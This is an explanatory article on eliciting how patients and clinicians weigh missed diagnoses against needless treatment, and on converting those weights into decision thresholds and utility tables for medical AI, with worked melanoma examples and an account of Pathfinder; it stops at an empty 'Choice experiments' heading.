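# Eliciting clinician and patient preferences over diagnostic outcomes and turning them into objectives for medical AI

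## Why a diagnostic AI needs value judgements as well as probabilities

A diagnostic AI uses information about a patient, such as a photograph of a mole, to estimate the probability of each of several diseases. The doctor and patient must then decide whether to remove the mole, monitor it, or leave it alone. Their decision depends both on these probabilities and on how bad it would be to miss a disease or to treat someone who does not have it. Preference elicitation means getting people to state or reveal how they weigh such outcomes. In medical AI, the purpose is to turn their answers into numbers that a system can use, either as the probability at which it recommends treatment or as the rewards it receives during training.

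Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, credit the medical decision analysts of the 1950s with separating the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is to a given person. They give the example of a 14-year-old boy, short but with no clear hormone deficiency, whose doctor is considering growth hormone. The boy may think that even a possible two extra centimetres justify two years of daily injections. His doctor and his insurer may disagree, even if they accept the same estimate of how much he would grow. Value judgements also enter an AI system in other ways, such as through the choice of training data, but the weighing of errors is unusual because decision theory has an exact formula for it.

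### One lesion, two possible mistakes

Suppose an AI gives a skin lesion a 10% chance of being melanoma, a skin cancer that can be fatal. For simplicity, assume that if the lesion isn't melanoma, it is a harmless mole, and that the only options are to remove it or leave it.

The 10% figure is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About one in ten of the lesions it puts at 10% should then be a melanoma. A clinic that excises 100 such lesions removes 10 melanomas and 90 harmless moles, which are false positives. A clinic that leaves all 100 spares 90 people a scar but misses 10 melanomas, which are false negatives. Both clinics have the same information, so judging which does better means deciding whether catching 10 melanomas is worth 90 needless excisions.

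### The threshold rule

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a general answer in 1975. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit them with the first derivation. It starts from four utilities, one for each combination of treated or untreated with diseased or healthy. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the two differences that matter:

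- B, the benefit of treating a diseased person, is the utility of being treated when diseased minus the utility of going untreated when diseased. It is also what the patient loses through a false negative.
- H, the harm of treating a healthy person, is the utility of going untreated when healthy minus the utility of being treated when healthy. It is what the patient loses through a false positive.

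Let p be the probability of disease. Treatment brings the benefit B with probability p and the harm H with probability 1 − p. Its expected utility, the average with each condition weighted by its probability, therefore beats that of leaving the patient alone when

p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of disease above which one should act. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so nobody has to measure either in absolute units. The threshold someone uses also implies a ratio, since anyone who acts at a threshold t behaves as though B were (1 − t)/t times H. Acting at 5% implies that B is 95/5 = 19 times H. Acting at 10% implies a ratio of 9, and acting at 2% a ratio of 49.

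A patient who puts B at 19 times H has a threshold of 5% and should have the lesion with a 10% probability of melanoma excised, while one who puts B at 5 times H has a threshold of about 17% and should not. The patients weigh the outcomes differently, and neither is mistaken about melanoma. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, interpret thresholds for prostate biopsy in the same way: a doctor with a 10% threshold considers missing a high-grade cancer nine times worse than doing a needless biopsy. They think a threshold below 2 or 3% would be hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy, which is far less risky.

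Dominitz and Manski also work through a special case that ties the threshold directly to a utility scale. Assume that treatment leaves the patient equally well off whether or not the disease was present, as when surgery always removes the cancer and always leaves the same scar. Give the value 1 to being healthy and left alone, and 0 to being diseased and left alone. The threshold is then 1 minus the utility of being treated. If a patient puts life with the scar at 0.95, the threshold is 5%. (Real excision does not always cure melanoma, so this is a simplification.)

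Dominitz and Manski note that Charles Elkan derived the rule again in 2001 for machine learning, under the name of cost-sensitive learning, and *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to judge language models. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the rule requires utilities that do not change with the probability of disease. If doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, the calculation can count that event twice, once in the probability and once in the utilities. When a further test is available, the decision has two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing and another between testing and treating straight away. Pauker and Kassirer derived them in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

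### What moving the threshold does

At a given threshold, a system's sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Each threshold gives one pair of values, called the system's operating point.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show the effect with ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They first derived a threshold from the rough percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness after each result: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for an operation on a benign tumour and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. The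 table compares this threshold with others. Its sensitivities and specificities come from their paper, and its counts per 1,000 patients assume that 41% have cancer, as in their data.

| Threshold | Implied B ÷ H | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 |
| 10% | 9 | 97% | 70% | 12 | 177 |
| 20% | 4 | 93% | 80% | 29 | 118 |
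| 31% | 2.2 | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 |
| 50% | 1 | 76% | 90% | 98 | 59 |

The model is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 6% finds 90 more cancers per 1,000 women but adds 171 false positives. Clinicians disagree about where to set the threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that discussions about ADNEX with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. In the formula, a 5% threshold means B is 19 times H, and a 40% threshold means B is 1.5 times H.

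All of this assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten. The model would still rank patients in the same order, so its area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a model separates diseased from healthy people, would not change. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy he ought to have, however carefully the threshold for biopsy had been chosen.

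### Defaults are value judgements too

Developers who have never asked anyone about harms and benefits usually call a case positive when its probability exceeds 50%. By the formula, this is correct only if H equals B, meaning that an unnecessary excision is exactly as bad as a missed melanoma. Dominitz and Manski regard the 50% cutoff as a convention without a clear principle behind it, justified when the two errors are equally bad and the model is right, but generally not otherwise.

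The choice of risk threshold can have a large practical effect. A February 2026 study of deaths after hip fracture surgery, *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification following hip fracture*, found that a 50% threshold identified only 12.8% of the patients who died within a year, though it correctly classified 95.1% of the survivors.

Choosing the threshold from the data still involves a value judgement. One common method picks the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total, which again treats all mistakes as equally bad. With perfectly calibrated probabilities this would lead back to 50%. In the ovarian data it led to 31%, which suggests either that the model somewhat underestimated risk for those patients or that chance played a part, and Wynants and colleagues warn that another sample could give another answer. A second method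 maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The hip fracture study used this method and arrived at a threshold of 34%, with a sensitivity of 51.7% and a specificity of 75.0%. Van Calster and colleagues object that the index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, and so implicitly sets the best threshold at the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. The method therefore implies that B is 49 times H in a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, but only 4 times H in a clinic where 20% are, even though patients in the two clinics may feel exactly the same about scars and cancer.

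Clinical guidelines can also contain hidden judgements of this kind. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that recommends preventive treatment for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.7%, and surveillance for those below. Taken at face value, this threshold implies that B is about 58 times H. They found no explanation of the figure in the guideline's documentation, and thought it odd that it does not vary with age or other illnesses. Their literature search suggests that people who set thresholds in practice have seldom used Pauker and Kassirer's result. One reason, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, is that the thresholds it yields have often looked implausibly far from what doctors do.

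### Why several cancers need a table

Besides melanoma and harmless lesions, patients may have basal cell carcinoma, which is cancerous but much less often fatal than melanoma, or a precancerous patch that a doctor can treat locally without excision. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) trained a model on a table of rewards and penalties written by dermatologists. They hold that missing melanoma should carry a higher penalty than missing other skin cancers.

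When there are several possible conditions, choosing the most probable diagnosis can lead to a serious error. If a lesion has a 40% chance of being a harmless mole, a 35% chance of being melanoma and a 25% chance of being basal cell carcinoma, the most probable diagnosis is the mole, but the chance of cancer is 60%. A single threshold on the total chance of cancer would flag this lesion, but it would treat a 10% chance of melanoma the same as a 10% chance of basal cell carcinoma.

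Separate thresholds for each cancer do not fully solve the problem either. Suppose, for illustration, that excising a harmless mole does 1 unit of harm, while excising a melanoma brings 19 units of benefit and excising a basal cell carcinoma brings 4. If each cancer is weighed alone against a harmless mole, the threshold for excision is a 5% chance of melanoma or a 20% chance of basal cell carcinoma. A lesion with a 4% chance of melanoma, an 8% chance of basal cell carcinoma and an 88% chance of being harmless falls below both thresholds. Yet the expected gain from excising it is 0.04 × 19 + 0.08 × 4 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.20, so excision is the better choice.

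The general method is to assign a utility to every action under every condition, multiply each utility by the probability of the condition, sum the products for each action and choose the action with the highest total. The grid of utilities is called a reward table or utility table. With two conditions and two actions, the method reduces to Pauker and Kassirer's threshold.

### Outcomes, risk and opinions about AI

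The numbers in such a table should represent a particular person's preferences over outcomes, such as how much worse that person considers a missed melanoma than a scar. Two other things are easy to mistake for these preferences.

One is a person's attitude to risk. If the patient who puts life with a scar at 0.95 has a 3% chance of melanoma, leaving the lesion gives a 97% chance of 1 and a 3% chance of 0. The average is 0.97, so expected utility favours leaving it. A cautious patient might still want it out. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, observes of a similar case that withholding treatment carries both the best and the worst possible outcome, while treating guarantees something in between. Makins describes the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives each person a risk function alongside their probabilities and utilities and counts risk attitude as neither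 a belief nor a desire. If, for illustration, that function squares the chance of the good outcome, leaving the lesion is worth only 0.94, and the patient's threshold for treatment drops from 5% to about 2.5%. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Risk Preferences*, also find that risk aversion lowers the threshold, because effective treatment removes the worst outcome. This makes it harder to infer values from behaviour, since a threshold of 2.5% may come from a risk-neutral person who puts B at 39 times H or from a cautious one who puts it at 19 times H.

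The other is an opinion about whether to use AI at all. One patient may insist that a doctor look at every image and another may be happy to let software decide alone, but neither has said how many needless excisions they would accept to catch one melanoma, and the two might fill in identical tables. Such opinions bear on whether a clinic should use a system and who should check its output, but they can't be converted into a threshold. They can still affect answers about outcomes. For example, a person may ask for a lower threshold because they suspect the software understates risk, rather than because of how they weigh scars against cancer.

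### From a question to an objective

Getting from a person's judgement to a system that acts on it takes several steps:

1. Fix the list of conditions and actions, which determines the cells of the table.
2. Choose whom to ask, and put questions to them whose answers reveal how they weigh the outcomes.
3. Convert the answers into numbers on a common scale.
4. Where several people have answered, combine their tables or thresholds into one, or decide to keep them separate.
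5. Apply the result to the model's probabilities as a decision rule, or use it as the reward in training.
6. Test whether the system's choices on new patients follow the preferences that went in.

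## Building a table of harms and benefits

Building a reward table requires choosing its rows (the conditions the patient may actually have), its columns (the possible diagnoses or actions) and a scale, then filling in the cells. Much of the difficulty comes from the table's size. Seven skin conditions and seven possible diagnoses already make 49 cells. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), cost-based methods are hard to extend beyond two classes because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of conditions.

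### Columns for diagnoses or for actions

The rows should cover, without overlap, every condition the model gives a probability for, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The columns can be diagnoses or management decisions. Barata and colleagues used both kinds of table for skin lesions.

A cell in a table over diagnoses records, for example, how bad it is to have melanoma and be told it is a mole. That depends on what happens to the patient next, so whoever fills in the cell must assume a treatment for each diagnosis. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, faced this problem with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system whose treatment also depends on how far it has spread. He averaged over such facts when they would be unknown at the time of diagnosis.

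A table over actions lists treatments directly. It can also include options that correspond to no diagnosis, such as photographing a doubtful mole again in a few months. Both kinds of table go out of date when treatments change, but this is easier to overlook in a table over diagnoses because its columns don't list treatments.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models' triage in Nigerian primary care, classifies cases by urgency instead of disease. The table's rows are the correct urgency levels, its columns are the levels the model chose, and each kind of error has a clinical penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly erred by rating "refer today" cases as too urgent, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly erred by downgrading "refer now" cases to "refer today". A simple count of correct answers would weight these errors equally. The table is compact, but someone must first decide how urgent each case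 is, which is partly a value judgement too.

### An invented example

A utility scale needs two anchor points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. The table below gives 100 to a nevus (an ordinary mole) that the doctor dismisses and 0 to a melanoma that the doctor dismisses. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| True condition | Excise | Monitor | Dismiss |
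|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 76 | 50 | 0 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 94 | 90 | 78 |
| Nevus | 96 | 99 | 100 |

Excising a melanoma scores only 76 because the patient has still had a dangerous cancer, which surgery may not have cured. Basal cell carcinoma usually grows slowly, so monitoring it scores only 4 points less than excising it at once. Excising a nevus also lowers the score by 4 points. The table therefore implies that a needless excision is as bad as a delay in treating a basal cell carcinoma, and anyone who disagrees would need to change one of the numbers. Comparing gaps in different rows is a useful check on any table.

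The earlier lesion has a 4% chance of being melanoma, an 8% chance of being basal cell carcinoma and an 88% chance of being a nevus. Its expected utility is 95.0 with excision, 96.3 with monitoring and 94.2 with dismissal, so monitoring is best. If the builder had left out the monitoring column, the same values and probabilities would have led to excision.

### Which numbers matter

Not all nine numbers affect the recommendations. Adding a constant c to every cell in the melanoma row raises the expected utility of every action by the same amount, c times the probability of melanoma, so the best action stays the best. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number multiplies every expected utility by that number, and again no decision changes. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, prove both results for any number of classes.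 (Their tables have the decisions in rows and the true classes in columns, a common layout in machine learning.)

In the invented table, one can therefore subtract each row's "dismiss" value from the whole row and then divide everything by 4:

| True condition | Excise | Monitor | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 19 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Nevus | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

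This table leads to the same recommendation as the original for every lesion. For the lesion above, excision gains 0.20 over dismissal and monitoring gains 0.52. If a lesion can only be a melanoma or a nevus, monitoring is the best choice under both tables when the chance of melanoma is between about 2% and 10%, and excision is best when it is higher.

A table with n conditions and m actions has n × m cells. Setting one cell in each row to zero removes n of them, and fixing the unit removes one more. That leaves n(m − 1) − 1 numbers that can affect decisions, or 5 in the invented example. A 7 by 7 table over diagnoses has 41 such numbers, while one with the same seven conditions and four actions has 20.

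A 2 by 2 table of harms and benefits has only one free parameter that affects decisions, the decision threshold. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the net harm of treating one who doesn't. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that, as long as H + B is not zero, a 2 by 2 cost table is equivalent to one with zeros for correct decisions, c for a false positive and 1 − c for a false negative. Here c equals H/(H + B), which is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold.

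Developers can convert a table of benefits into a table of harms without changing the decision threshold. An example in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives 4 points for classifying a positive case correctly, 1 point for classifying a negative case correctly and 0 for errors. Subtracting each entry in the positive row from 4 and each entry in the negative row from 1 produces a table of harms, in which a missed case scores 4, a false alarm scores 1 and correct answers score 0. Both tables give a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

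O'Brien and colleagues also show that some changes that look equally harmless do alter decisions. Subtracting 2 points from every cell in the original excision column, perhaps to allow for the price of surgery, makes excision less attractive for every lesion. Doubling every number in the melanoma row has the same effect on decisions as doubling the odds of melanoma, because the calculation multiplies utilities by probabilities. Every row must therefore use the same unit, though rows can have different zero points.

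In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) warns against measuring different cells of a cost table from different baselines. His example is a table published with a dataset of German loan applicants, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so Elkan argues that refusing a good customer should have the same cost as refusing someone who would default.

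This mistake doesn't affect decisions about individual applicants, because subtracting 1 from both good-customer costs makes the table consistent without changing any decision. It matters when the bank adds up its results, because the original table gives misleading comparisons between groups with different shares of good customers. A medical table that gives every correct diagnosis the same score has the same limitation. It can be adequate for choosing what to do about a lesion, but it can't show how much worse off a patient with a treated melanoma is than one with a harmless mole.

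Elkan also describes a check for useless columns. If one action scores at least as well as another under every condition, the second can never be the better choice, whatever the probabilities of the conditions. A useless column may mean that some cells were filled in incorrectly.

### Pathfinder's 3,600 cells

Heckerman gives a detailed account of building a much larger table for Pathfinder, a program begun in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. A pathologist examines a node under the microscope and names a disease, and the patient's physician bases treatment on that diagnosis. Heckerman cites evidence that non-specialists' diagnoses disagreed with those of experts as much as half the time.

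Pathfinder covered about 60 diseases, so its table over diagnoses had about 3,600 cells. Heckerman filled it using the preferences of Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who had supplied the program's medical knowledge. Some errors were minor. If a doctor mistook a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, which antibiotics can cure, the patient would take antibiotics needlessly for several weeks. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection was often fatal. Immediate treatment gave a 90% chance of a cure, but the chance fell below 20% if treatment was delayed until major symptoms appeared and the patient came back.

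Nathwani first grouped diseases that had the same treatment and prognosis, which left 36 groups and 1,296 cells. He and Heckerman then broke many of the cells into parts, such as the harm of a disease when doctors treat it correctly, the harm of delaying that treatment, and the harm of a treatment the patient did not need. They could then use a single figure for unnecessary surgery, for example, in many cells. This avoided more than 80% of the direct assessments, leaving fewer than about 260. The whole job took about 60 hours.

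*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988), Heckerman's earlier paper on Pathfinder, describes the steps in building a smaller table, with 51 diseases in 26 groups. Nathwani first ranked the diseases by how bad each would be if correctly diagnosed. He then put numbers on them, and changed the ranking considerably as he did so. About halfway through he exclaimed, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" This is one person's experience, but it suggests that even experts may change their rankings when they have to say how large the differences are.

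For each misdiagnosis, Nathwani adjusted the value of the most similar cell he had already filled. Mistaking sinus hyperplasia, a benign condition, for cat-scratch disease differed from a correct diagnosis only in the unnecessary antibiotics, which he would have paid $100 to avoid. In a case like this, the choice between the two diagnoses depends only on the $100 difference, because the number he started from is included in both cells.

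### One unit for antibiotics and death

The table needed a scale that covered harms as small as a course of antibiotics and as large as a probable death. Small harms matter because a doctor may have to weigh a large chance of a small harm against a small chance of a large one. For instance, a patient with a 1 in 1,000 chance of syphilis may reasonably prefer to take antibiotics.

Earlier analysts had tried to value every outcome in money. Suppose someone would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000. If the price rises in proportion to the risk, that person should agree to certain death for $10 million, which Heckerman calls absurd. He instead used a model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, in which the price is proportional to the risk only for small risks, typically below 1 in 1,000. For larger risks it is far from proportional, and beyond some level no amount of money is enough.

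Pathfinder's table used the micromort as its unit, a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. For serious outcomes, Nathwani stated what chance of death he would accept to escape the disease and the misdiagnosis and be healthy again, a form of the standard gamble. For minor outcomes, he stated how much he would pay to avoid them, and Heckerman converted the amounts at $20 per micromort. At that rate, paying $100 to avoid antibiotics is equivalent to accepting 5 micromorts.

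The $20 rate came from asking Nathwani what he would pay to avoid chances of death ranging from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. The amounts he gave were proportional to the risk to within a factor of two, with a median equivalent to $20 per micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death). But these risks are at or above the top of the range in which Howard's model is typically proportional, so the rate is only a rough guide to how he would price a few micromorts.

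In the earlier paper, Heckerman reported a rate of $10 per micromort. Using $10 instead of $20 doubles the number of micromorts for antibiotics and everything else that Nathwani priced in money, but does not change the values of outcomes he judged directly as chances of death. Minor harms then weigh twice as much against major ones, which can change the best diagnosis.

### The expert's professional biases

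Nathwani's initial preferences differed from a typical patient's, which Heckerman attributes to Nathwani's profession. Experts like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment and prognosis because this helps research and may benefit future patients. They also find wrong diagnoses embarrassing and worry about legal liability. Heckerman asked Nathwani to ignore these considerations and imagine that he had each disease himself.

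Because of professional concerns like these, a table can penalize errors that make no difference to the patient. Grouping the diseases removes the most obvious of these penalties, since confusing two diseases in the same group is no longer penalized. It leaves any exaggerated penalties for confusing diseases in different groups, and telling people to ignore embarrassment may not remove its influence.

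The table at least differed from Nathwani's professional reactions. He also rated the probabilities from two versions of Pathfinder on a scale from 0 to 10. In one case he gave one version a 1 and the other a 10, although according to the table neither version's diagnosis harmed the patient. Heckerman suggests that experts are "hypersensitive" to diagnostic errors because their integrity is at stake.

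Heckerman did not present Nathwani's values as universal. A patient's preferences may depend on age, sex and state of health, and the results apply to a patient only to the extent that the patient shares the preferences in the table. In the earlier paper, he recommended that future studies use a clinician who might know more about what typical patients want.

### Scoring two versions of Pathfinder

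Heckerman used the table to find out whether a more elaborate version of Pathfinder had been worth the effort. Pathfinder III assumed that, once the disease is known, the features seen under the microscope are independent of one another. Pathfinder IV used the same table but allowed for connections between the features, and it took about 40 hours longer to build.

A non-specialist pathologist recorded the features in 53 cases, and Nathwani estimated the probability of each disease from those records. For each case, Heckerman identified the diagnosis with the highest expected utility under Nathwani's probabilities and the one with the highest expected utility under each version's probabilities. The loss was the difference in expected utility between the two diagnoses, using Nathwani's probabilities for both.

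The mean loss was 340 micromorts per case for Pathfinder III and 16 for Pathfinder IV. At $20 per micromort, Heckerman valued the improvement at about $6,000 per case. He put the combined cost of his and Nathwani's time at $400 an hour and calculated that the extra work would pay for itself after three cases, or seven including the 60 hours spent on the table.

The statistical support for this difference is weak. Pathfinder III agreed with Nathwani's best diagnosis in 47 of the 53 cases and Pathfinder IV in 50, so both averages depend on a handful of errors. A single case accounts for 63% of Pathfinder III's total loss, and without it, its mean loss would be about 128 micromorts. A permutation test found that a difference at least this large would arise about 8% of the time if the two versions were equally good, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Nathwani also supplied the preferences,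 the program's medical knowledge and the probabilities that served as the correct answers, so the comparison can't show how well either version would serve patients with other values.

The table seems to have changed few diagnoses. In the earlier study, which had 24 usable cases, choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility instead of the most probable one saved an average of only 20 micromorts, which was not statistically significant. By comparison, the average patient faced a loss of 205,804 micromorts from the illness itself, equivalent to about a 1 in 5 chance of death, even with the best available diagnosis. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases in the same treatment group, so the table could make little difference. Heckerman cautions against assuming the same of other fields.

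In the book, Heckerman reports that Pathfinder's diagnoses were somewhat sensitive to the numbers in the table. Because patients' preferences vary, he did not let the program choose a diagnosis when more than one disease remained possible. Pathfinder showed the pathologist the probabilities. It still used the table to suggest which features to examine next, because those suggestions were not sensitive to the table's numbers. He hoped that doctors and patients would eventually choose treatments together using a shared decision model.

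## Methods for asking people how they weigh outcomes

Filling in Pathfinder's table took about 60 hours of work with one expert. Most patients and doctors can spare only a few minutes, so researchers have devised shorter sets of questions. Each question format relies on different assumptions, and the same person can get very different thresholds depending on the format used.

### Rating scales, gambles and years of life

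A rating scale asks people to place each outcome on a line, often with death at 0 and perfect health at 100. The ratings can go straight into a utility table. Yu and colleagues call rating scales the simplest approach, but note that they don't handle the uncertainty in medical decisions well. A person also gives up nothing by rating a needless excision 90 instead of 96, but if leaving a harmless mole alone scores 100, the lower rating raises H, the harm of a false positive, from 4 to 10.

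The standard gamble tests how much risk of death people would accept to avoid poorer health. They choose between living some number of years in poorer health for certain and a gamble that gives them the same number of years in normal health with probability p and death with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until they have no preference between the two, and that p is the utility of the poorer health. This assumes that people judge gambles by expected utility. Cautious people demand a higher p because they dislike the gamble itself. If someone's risk function squares the chance of the good outcome, as in the earlier illustration, an outcome they value at 0.96 is recorded as 0.98, which halves the recorded harm from 0.04 to 0.02.

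The time trade-off replaces the gamble with years of life. If 19 years in good health seem as good as 20 years with a condition, the condition has a utility of 19/20, or 0.95. The method avoids probabilities, but it assumes that a year is worth the same whenever it comes. It also suits lasting conditions better than a single false alarm. A utility of 0.96 for a needless excision would mean giving up almost ten months of a 20-year life to avoid one scar. If someone refuses to give up even a day, H is zero and so is the threshold, which would mean excising every mole.

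Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, argue that the standard gamble and the time trade-off are slow, hard to understand and prone to bias, and that rating scales are easy but don't capture trade-offs. They add that no method has proved better than the others.

### Asking for the threshold itself

One shortcut is to ask, "At what probability would you treat?" *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews two studies that asked health workers this question and also calculated a threshold from the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment. In Rwanda, 28 participants gave a threshold of 52.5%, but the calculated thresholds ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 participants gave a threshold of 25%, while the calculated thresholds ranged from 2.0%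 to 5.9%.

Taken literally, a threshold of 52.5% means that treating someone who doesn't have tuberculosis is slightly worse than leaving a case untreated. Misjudged medical facts don't seem to explain the gap, since in Rwanda the calculated threshold was 2.8% with the participants' own estimates of the harms and 2.7% with estimates from the literature. De Rooij and colleagues conclude that the gap arises when people combine the harms into a threshold. People may do this badly, but the formula may also leave out something they care about. Clinicians in these studies seemed to regard a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than one caused by treatment the patient needed.

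Researchers can also infer the threshold from decisions. They present a clinician with written cases that have different probabilities of disease, ask what the clinician would do in each, and fit a curve to the answers. The threshold is the probability at which the clinician is as likely to act as not. In one such study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, the threshold for treating possible tuberculosis in hospital patients with HIV was 79.6% for stable patients and 3.4% for unstable patients. A question about the threshold may therefore have no single answer unless it specifies how ill the patient is.

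*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) compared written cases with a group exercise. In the exercise, postgraduate students, most of them doctors, listed all the harms of acting wrongly (false positives) and of failing to act, discussed them, and then divided 100 points among them. The action threshold was the share of points given to the harms of false positives. The exercise gave thresholds of about 50% for starting treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, and the written cases gave 36%.

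The list of harms may influence the result, because people tend to give every item some points. Two groups considered when to switch HIV treatment. One listed 4 harms of switching wrongly and 7 of failing to switch, and its threshold for switching was 24%. The other listed 7 and 6, and its threshold was 46%. Two groups are too few to show that the lists caused the difference, but splitting one harm into three can easily distort the result.

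Clinicians can respond consistently to written cases. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (2022), clinicians' treatment threshold was 62.8% before they saw a test result and 59.4% afterwards. Consistent responses may still reflect habit, though, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that thresholds inferred from behaviour may come from guidelines. In that case, the method measures the value judgement behind the guideline instead of the clinician's own.

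### Regret scales

Tsalatsanis and colleagues wanted something as easy as a rating scale that still captured a trade-off. They ask a physician two questions, each answered from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret the physician could feel):

1. How much would you regret failing to give a treatment that, in retrospect, the patient needed?
2. How much would you regret giving a treatment that turned out to be unnecessary?

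The first answer stands for B, the benefit of treating a diseased patient, and the second for H. The threshold is the second answer divided by the sum of both, so answers of 60 and 30 give 30/90, or 33%. In their example, two imaginary physicians consider a prostate biopsy for a man with a 20% chance of cancer. One answers 50 and 10, which gives a threshold of about 17%, so this physician would consider a biopsy. The other answers 70 and 60, which gives a threshold of 46%, and would not.

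The method assumes that regret is proportional to the utility lost through a mistake, and that nobody regrets a correct decision. Under these assumptions the formula is the same as Pauker and Kassirer's, so only the questions are new. Economists' regret theory goes further by adding regret, and rejoicing at having chosen well, to the utility of the outcome (*Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, 2018).

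In a follow-up question, the physician imagines 100 men who each have a 20% chance of cancer, and says how many of the 20 expected to have it they could tolerate leaving without a biopsy. The first physician answers one, or 5%. This is taken to mean that they could comfortably withhold a biopsy when the chance of cancer is below 5%. Between 5% and their threshold of 17%, they would still favour withholding it, but less comfortably.

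In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested the scales on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. For one case of possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, the ratio of B to H ranged from 0.75 (a threshold of 57%) to 49.5 (2%), with a median of about 3.2 (24%).

The regret thresholds matched participants' treatment choices somewhat better than thresholds calculated from published benefits and harms, but the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance and the results varied by case. In one clot case, the published figures favoured treatment but only 16 of the 41 participants chose it, so the published thresholds matched 16 choices, while the regret thresholds matched 31. In a leukaemia case where the published figures strongly favoured treatment, the regret thresholds matched only 23 choices, while the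 published thresholds matched 36.

### One lesion, two thresholds

A hypothetical patient has a lesion with a 10% chance of melanoma and must choose whether to have it excised. For the standard gamble, the interviewer replaces death and normal health with the worst and best outcomes of this decision, a missed melanoma (0) and a harmless mole left alone (1). The patient considers a needless excision as good as a gamble between these outcomes with a 96% chance of the best one, and an excised melanoma as good as a gamble with a 76% chance. The harm of a needless excision, H, is then 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and the benefit of excising a melanoma, B, is 0.76 − 0 = 0.76. The threshold is H/(H + B) = 0.04/0.80 = 5%. The chance of melanoma is above this threshold, so the patient should have the excision.

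The same patient then rates regret at 90 for a missed melanoma and 20 for a needless excision. These answers seem reasonable too, but they give a threshold of 20/110, or 18%, so the patient should leave the lesion alone. The table shows how the threshold changes with the answer about needless excision when the answers about melanoma stay the same.

| Method | Answer about needless excision | Threshold |
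|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 0.98 | 2.6% |
| Standard gamble | 0.96 | 5% |
| Standard gamble | 0.90 | 12% |
| Regret scale | 5 | 5% |
| Regret scale | 10 | 10% |
| Regret scale | 20 | 18% |

Both methods are unreliable when one mistake is much worse than the other, because the threshold then depends heavily on a small number, and people state small numbers imprecisely. To match the 5% from the gamble, the patient would have to rate the regret of a needless excision at about 5 out of 100. Someone who means "a little regret" might just as easily choose 10 or 20.

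### Choice experiments

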